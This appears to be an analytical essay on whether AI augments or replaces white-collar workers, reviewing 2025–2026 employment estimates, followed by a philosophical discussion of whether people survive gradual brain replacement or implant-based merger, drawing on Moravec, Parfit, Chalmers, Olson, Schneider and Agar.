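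*From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, by David Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research, treats augmentation and automation as stages rather than alternatives. In software, AI first suggests lines of code, then writes and tests whole sections, and finally plans and builds programs while people define the problem and edit the result. Competition drives the last step, because a new firm without old procedures to protect will eventually show that the redesigned process works better.

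The coding example is a problem for Brynjolfsson, because a developer who chose the suggestion tool because it augmented programmers was using an early form of the technology that later did their work. His own account of knowledge suggests why. He says workers have bargaining power partly because much of what they know exists only in their heads, and they lose that power when the knowledge moves into machines. An assistant that learns from its users moves their knowledge into a machine. His argument about new products has a similar gap, because nothing guarantees that people will make them.

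But Rothschild and colleagues don't think the outcome is fixed either. They describe automation as a transitional stage and expect people to move on to higher-level work, although they give little reason why machines wouldn't take over that work too. They also say that people's choices now will affect how widely the gains spread. The two views are compatible if the choices are about how fast the change happens and who owns the capital. A fairer tax system could lengthen the period in which machines complement people, and give people more time to acquire capital, even if it couldn't make that period permanent.

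### What employment figures show so far

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Firms have cut these jobs mostly by not hiring rather than by dismissing people, much as farmers stopped breeding horses. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

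The number of missing jobs depends heavily on which years set the trend:

| Estimate | Years that set the trend | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Levanon, early 2026 | 2015–19 | 3 million |
| Axios, February 2026 | 2010–19 | 2.3 million |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November 2026 | 2005–19 | 1.5 million |

Gad Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* started from five good years, while the November report included the deep recession of 2008 and 2009. The estimates also seem to cover somewhat different jobs. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *“Missing” Workers and “Missing” Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2022), criticised an earlier estimate of this kind for assuming that the favourable conditions before the pandemic would continue.

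Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, thinks the gap reflects a lasting change because it keeps widening. But any halt in hiring that left employment flat would widen it by roughly 700,000 jobs a year, because his trend grows by 1.9% annually. His argument against blaming technology firms that hired too many people during the pandemic is better, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, and banks, insurers and consultancies account for much of the rest.

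The timing makes it hard to blame the decline on AI alone. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates peak employment in these industries to November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so the decline began before firms could have made much use of it. Even according to the November report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

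Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other work, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Experienced workers kept their jobs, and pay hardly moved. The 16% figure comes from the paper's November 2025 version, which was revised in August 2026. The losses were concentrated where AI automates tasks rather than augments people, so Brynjolfsson's distinction seems to matter at any one time. The result can't show whether AI will continue to augment people in the occupations where it does so now.

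European researchers have found a similar pattern. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms using AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms. The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) also reports that fewer young people are starting careers in exposed occupations, while overall employment is stable.

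Other American studies don't fit this pattern. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Its measure would miss a graduate who had hoped to be an analyst and took a job in a café. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment but slower real wage growth where people use AI heavily, especially among the lowest paid. This is nearly the reverse of the payroll result, but both could be right, since one study separates young workers from older ones and the other compares whole occupations.

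These figures can't show which model is correct, because in Hanson's model and most of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can grow until shortly before they collapse. Measuring the opposing forces separately would help, and Chandar and Klein Teeselink try to do this for 41 countries in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026). They divide the change in a firm's demand for workers after it adopts AI into the effects of higher productivity and of changes in what each kind of worker does.

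The wage ceiling suggests another sign to watch for, which is pay beginning to follow the price of AI. Where AI can do a whole job, pay should fall when the AI gets cheaper, even if demand for the work is rising.

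## Whether a person replaced part by part survives

Falling wages would hurt people who stay as they are but might not hurt someone who became a machine. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, perhaps by replacing the brain part by part.

Suppose everyone alive were replaced part by part with machinery over the next century, and the resulting machines kept the same names, loved the same children and finished the same half-written books. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but whether that was a catastrophe would depend on whether the original people had survived. If they had, humanity would only have changed its body, but if they hadn't, the replacement would have killed eight billion people and left very good imitations. Nobody could tell which had happened by watching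 the machines.

### Moravec's surgeon

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, describes how such a change might feel. The patient lies awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand measures the top few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that models what the cells there do. The program receives the same signals as the cells, so the surgeon can compare their outputs and correct the program until the outputs nearly match.

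The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, the program's signals override those of the tissue, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient looks out from a new body.

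In another version, from Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the surgeon works through clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so at one clump a second the operation would take about 27 years.

The story is persuasive because the patient never seems to die. Francescotti (2021) notes that it is tempting to believe people would survive losing their organic parts if the replacement were gradual enough. But Moravec's surgeon throws away the old tissue. If an assistant kept it alive, rebuilt the brain and put it back in the old body, two people would wake up remembering the start of the operation. The one in the old body would not think they had moved into a computer. Thomas Hobbes raised the same problem about a ship whose old planks somebody collects and reassembles. What the assistant does with the tissue doesn't change the computer, so if the patient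 isn't in the computer when the old brain is rebuilt, it is hard to see why throwing the tissue away would put them there.

### A pattern or an organism

Moravec would say that both of them are the patient. He thinks a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly." He compares a person to a message, which stays the same however many books it is printed in. Two copies of a person gradually become different people as their lives diverge. Destroying one copy immediately would therefore kill nobody, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

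Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. It is strange to think of a person this way, since an abstract object, such as a novel, can't have a headache. If one copy of the patient has a headache and the other doesn't, it is natural to count two people from the start. Moravec can answer that the copies have already begun to diverge. But he also says that a slightly old backup would save most of someone who died in an accident, which makes survival a matter of degree.

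The slow surgery is also unnecessary on the pattern view, because a machine that scanned the whole brain at once and destroyed it would preserve the pattern just as well. Moravec recommends this method for squeamish patients.

The philosopher Eric Olson holds that each person is a biological organism. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, he describes the transhumanist ideal as ceasing to be biological at all. If people are organisms, nobody could survive reaching that ideal. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker thought that if all her parts were gradually replaced with artificial ones, leaving a machine with a mind just like hers, she would be that machine. Olson replies that Baker agrees that an organism can't become an inorganic machine, so their disagreement is about whether she is an organism.

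Food becomes living tissue that helps to keep the organism going, and Moravec's program doesn't, so the fact that living bodies replace much of their matter doesn't help Baker. Olson's view has more trouble with transplants. If a surgeon moved a patient's brain into another body, most people would say that the patient had gone with it. On Olson's view, the patient is the organism and so stays behind without a brain, while someone else wakes up with the patient's memories.

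### Parfit's hundred operations

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this whole dispute mattered much less than people suppose. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, imagines that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him. Surgeons can replace every cell with a healthy replica in either of two ways. In Case One they perform a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting the replicas. In Case Two they remove the whole brain first and then insert all the replicas. Parfit reasons as follows:

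1. Both cases end with the same new cells in the same places, and with a person who has Parfit's memories and character.
2. In Case One the brain continues to exist, like a ship whose planks the crew gradually replaces. In Case Two it is destroyed and the body gets a new one.
3. Anyone who thinks a person lasts only as long as their brain must therefore say that Parfit survives Case One and dies in Case Two.
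4. But the cases differ only in the order in which the surgeons remove and insert the cells.
5. That order isn't important in itself.
6. If dying in Case Two consists only in that difference, then dying in that way isn't important either.

On this view, it matters mostly that someone in the future will be psychologically continuous with the patient, through links such as memory, intention and character. Whether to call that person the patient is a question about words, like whether a stereo with half its components replaced is the same stereo.

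The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that a trivial fact can become important because of the larger fact it helps make up. The order of the operations would then matter because the patient's life depends on it. Parfit answered that this objection treats language as more important than reality. If everyone already knows what will happen to the cells and the experiences, calling the outcome "death" doesn't add another event for the patient to fear. His answer assumes that people have no soul that might leave during Case Two. Parfit thought there could have been souls but saw no good evidence for them.

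The argument is convincing if nothing else differs between the two cases. But Parfit's replacements are living cells that do exactly what the old ones did, while Moravec's are software. Parfit didn't think it was a matter of words whether a creature was conscious or in pain. If the software felt nothing, the patient would have lost something that mattered, whatever anyone called the result.

### Whether experience would fade

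Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red, "qualia". Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that they would survive if each replacement part did the same job as the original:

1. Suppose that silicon can't support consciousness. A robot whose chips did exactly what a person's neurons do would then feel nothing.
2. Imagine replacing the person's neurons with such chips one at a time. The parts go on affecting one another as before, so behaviour stays the same.
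3. Since the person is conscious and the robot isn't, experience must disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a rich experience. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a jump.
5. If it fades, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might watch a basketball game and see the bright red uniforms as pale pink. He would still say and believe that they were bright red, because his brain's parts work as before.
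6. Joe would then be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, which is very hard to believe.
7. Experience therefore probably doesn't fade, and the robot is conscious after all.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who goes blind during such an operation. The patient wants to cry out but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's horror would have to show up somewhere in the brain, but that the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before.

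In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) offers a better reply. If people gradually replaced the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, at some point it would be unclear whether the statue still counted as bronze, but it would never become a bronze statue of someone else. If consciousness is a pattern of activity across a living brain as a whole, something similar could happen to Joe. It would become unclear whether he was having his original vivid experience, but he would never have a dim one instead. He would therefore never be both clearly conscious and badly mistaken about what he felt.

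This reply works only if there are borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen points out that people evolved from single-celled organisms by small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life is also hard to accept. Chalmers claims only that his conclusion is the most plausible, and it may still be, but Mogensen has given doubters a consistent alternative.

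The argument also doesn't cover chips that can't do everything neurons do, so Pearce could accept it and still deny that digital computers have minds. It is about consciousness rather than survival. A perfect duplicate of a patient, made while the patient was still alive, would be fully conscious but would seem to be somebody else.

### Schneider's doubts about merger

The philosopher Susan Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) separates the question of whether consciousness would continue from the question of whether the same person would survive. Microchips may be unable to support consciousness, in which case people who replaced the relevant parts of their brains with chips would lose it. Even if machines can be conscious, the mind that results from a merger may not be the person who agreed to it.

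Schneider points out that enhancement is a problem for supporters of merger even on the pattern view, which seems the most helpful to them. Someone who adds new senses, deletes bad habits and greatly enlarges their memory no longer has the pattern they started with. Supporters of merger would need to say how much can change before the person is gone, and why. Making the changes slowly doesn't obviously help. Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi argue that gradual uploading raises exactly the same problems as uploading all at once.

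Growing up also changes the pattern a great deal, and nobody thinks children die of it, so large changes can't always be fatal. But an adult still has the brain they had as a child, while someone who had merged completely would no longer have their original brain. Schneider mainly concludes that people should be cautious, since nobody knows which theory of survival is correct and the operation can't be undone.

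### Agar on what survivors might lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats uploading as a bet in *Humanity's End* (2010). By the time anyone can upload, medicine will probably also offer long and healthy lives to people who stay biological. A person who refuses to upload therefore gives up only some extra abilities, while a person who uploads dies if the machine turns out not to be conscious. This is a good reason for a healthy person to refuse, but a much weaker one for a patient with a week to live.

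Agar's other objection applies even if the person survives. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), he warns against changes so great that they alter how people value much of what they have experienced, believed and achieved. His example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with versions that share their memories but lack their emotional depth. A person can have good reason to refuse such a change even if they correctly predict that they would be content afterwards.

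Moravec's patient shows how this might happen. In the new body, the patient can turn a control from "slow" to "fast" and think a thousand times faster. A ten-second wait for an unenhanced spouse to answer a question then feels like nearly three hours. Moravec expects boredom to be a problem and suggests that patients edit their minds to delay it. But someone who has to do that to tolerate a conversation with their spouse has probably already lost much of what they valued in the marriage.

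Transhumanists can fairly reply that adults don't mourn their toys, and Agar objects only to too much enhancement. But children usually grow up alongside their friends, whereas Moravec's patient leaves a family behind.

### An implant that outgrows the brain

Moravec's surgeon keeps the mind the same and changes what it is made of. In many forecasts of merger, including Kurzweil's, the brain instead stays as it is and a machine adds more and more to it.

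An essay posted online in 2026 argues that people could survive this kind of growth and then discard the brain. An implant would begin nearly blank and supply perhaps 1% of a person's consciousness. Upgrades would raise its share to 20%, then 50%, and eventually nearly 100%, in steps small enough for the person to adjust and agree to each one. Doctors would then sedate the brain but not the implant. If the person's experience hardly changed, the brain would no longer be essential, and the implant could move into a robot. The robot could even kill the old body. The essay rejects ordinary uploading on the grounds that it only makes a copy.

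The percentages would be misleading even if somebody could measure a share of consciousness. If newcomers build around a village of 1,000 people until it becomes a town of 100,000, the original villagers are only 1% of the population, but they all still live there, and their small share wouldn't justify demolishing their homes. Similarly, an implant could grow to 99 times the size of the brain without taking over anything the brain does. Destroying the brain would then destroy everything the person had before the first operation.

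The plan works better if the person's memories and character also move into the implant. The essay predicts that the person's own thoughts and experiences will fill it, which would presumably transfer some of the old mind. But childhood memories that the person never recalled after the surgery might exist only in the brain. Before destroying the brain, somebody would have to check that everything important had been transferred, and the implant's share of consciousness doesn't measure that.

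The test under sedation could reveal a failure. If the implant reported that it couldn't remember its mother, nobody should go ahead. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the implant would report that it felt like the same person whether it was that person, a new mind with the same memories or a machine that felt nothing. A good enough imitation would also pass, and the essay itself raises the possibility that an implant could become a parasite that takes over the brain and imitates its owner.

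Repeated consent is a better safeguard early on than later, because the implant eventually does most of the thinking behind the person's consent. The essay suggests that removing the implant could be catastrophic once it does about 70% of the person's thinking, so from then on the person could only continue the replacement or halt it at that stage.

The plan therefore doesn't show that the person survives. It would be safer to replace the brain with exact equivalents first and add to it afterwards, but that wouldn't settle the disagreement between Moravec and Olson. It also wouldn't prevent the original person's memories from being outnumbered later, since Moravec expects uploaded people to swap skills and memories until they remember mostly other people's experiences. If a person is a pattern, that swapping might be more likely than the surgery to end the person.

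### What follows for the second stage

| What a person is | Exact equivalents replace the brain | An implant outgrows the brain, which is then destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern (Moravec) | The person survives | The person survives only if the implant has taken over the old pattern |
| An organism (Olson) | The person dies | The person dies |
| Nothing beyond body, brain and experiences (Parfit) | What matters survives, if the equivalents are conscious | Some of what matters survives, depending on how much carries over |

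If Moravec is right, a two-stage account can end with no biological humans and no deaths, as long as each person's pattern lasts. Olson's view implies that a complete merger kills everyone who undergoes it, even willingly. For Parfit, the amount lost depends on how much of each person's mental life continues and whether anyone is there to experience it. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) similarly asks whether uploading might serve people's interests just as well even if it couldn't move them into a computer.

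Researchers could find out whether a chip can do everything that a neuron does, which memories reach an implant, and how much a patient's character changes after each step. If no chip could ever replace the brain areas that consciousness depends on, Schneider would count that as evidence that silicon is the wrong material for consciousness.

A successful replacement would be harder to interpret. Chalmers imagines switching between a piece of brain and an equivalent circuit, and says everyone knows in advance that the patient will report no change. An exact equivalent would produce that report even if the patient's experience had changed, though someone who already believed that experience depends on how the parts work together would find the report reassuring.

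No experiment could show directly whether someone whose parts had been replaced was still the same person. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit considers operations that replace anything from 1% to 100% of someone's cells with exact duplicates. If there were a critical percentage at which the patient died, nobody could discover it, because whoever woke up would always believe they were the patient.

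A court might still have to decide whether the robot owned the patient's house. Parfit suggests that the law could count someone as surviving if surgeons had replaced less than half of their body. Such a rule would settle whether the robot owned the house, but not whether it was the same person as the patient.
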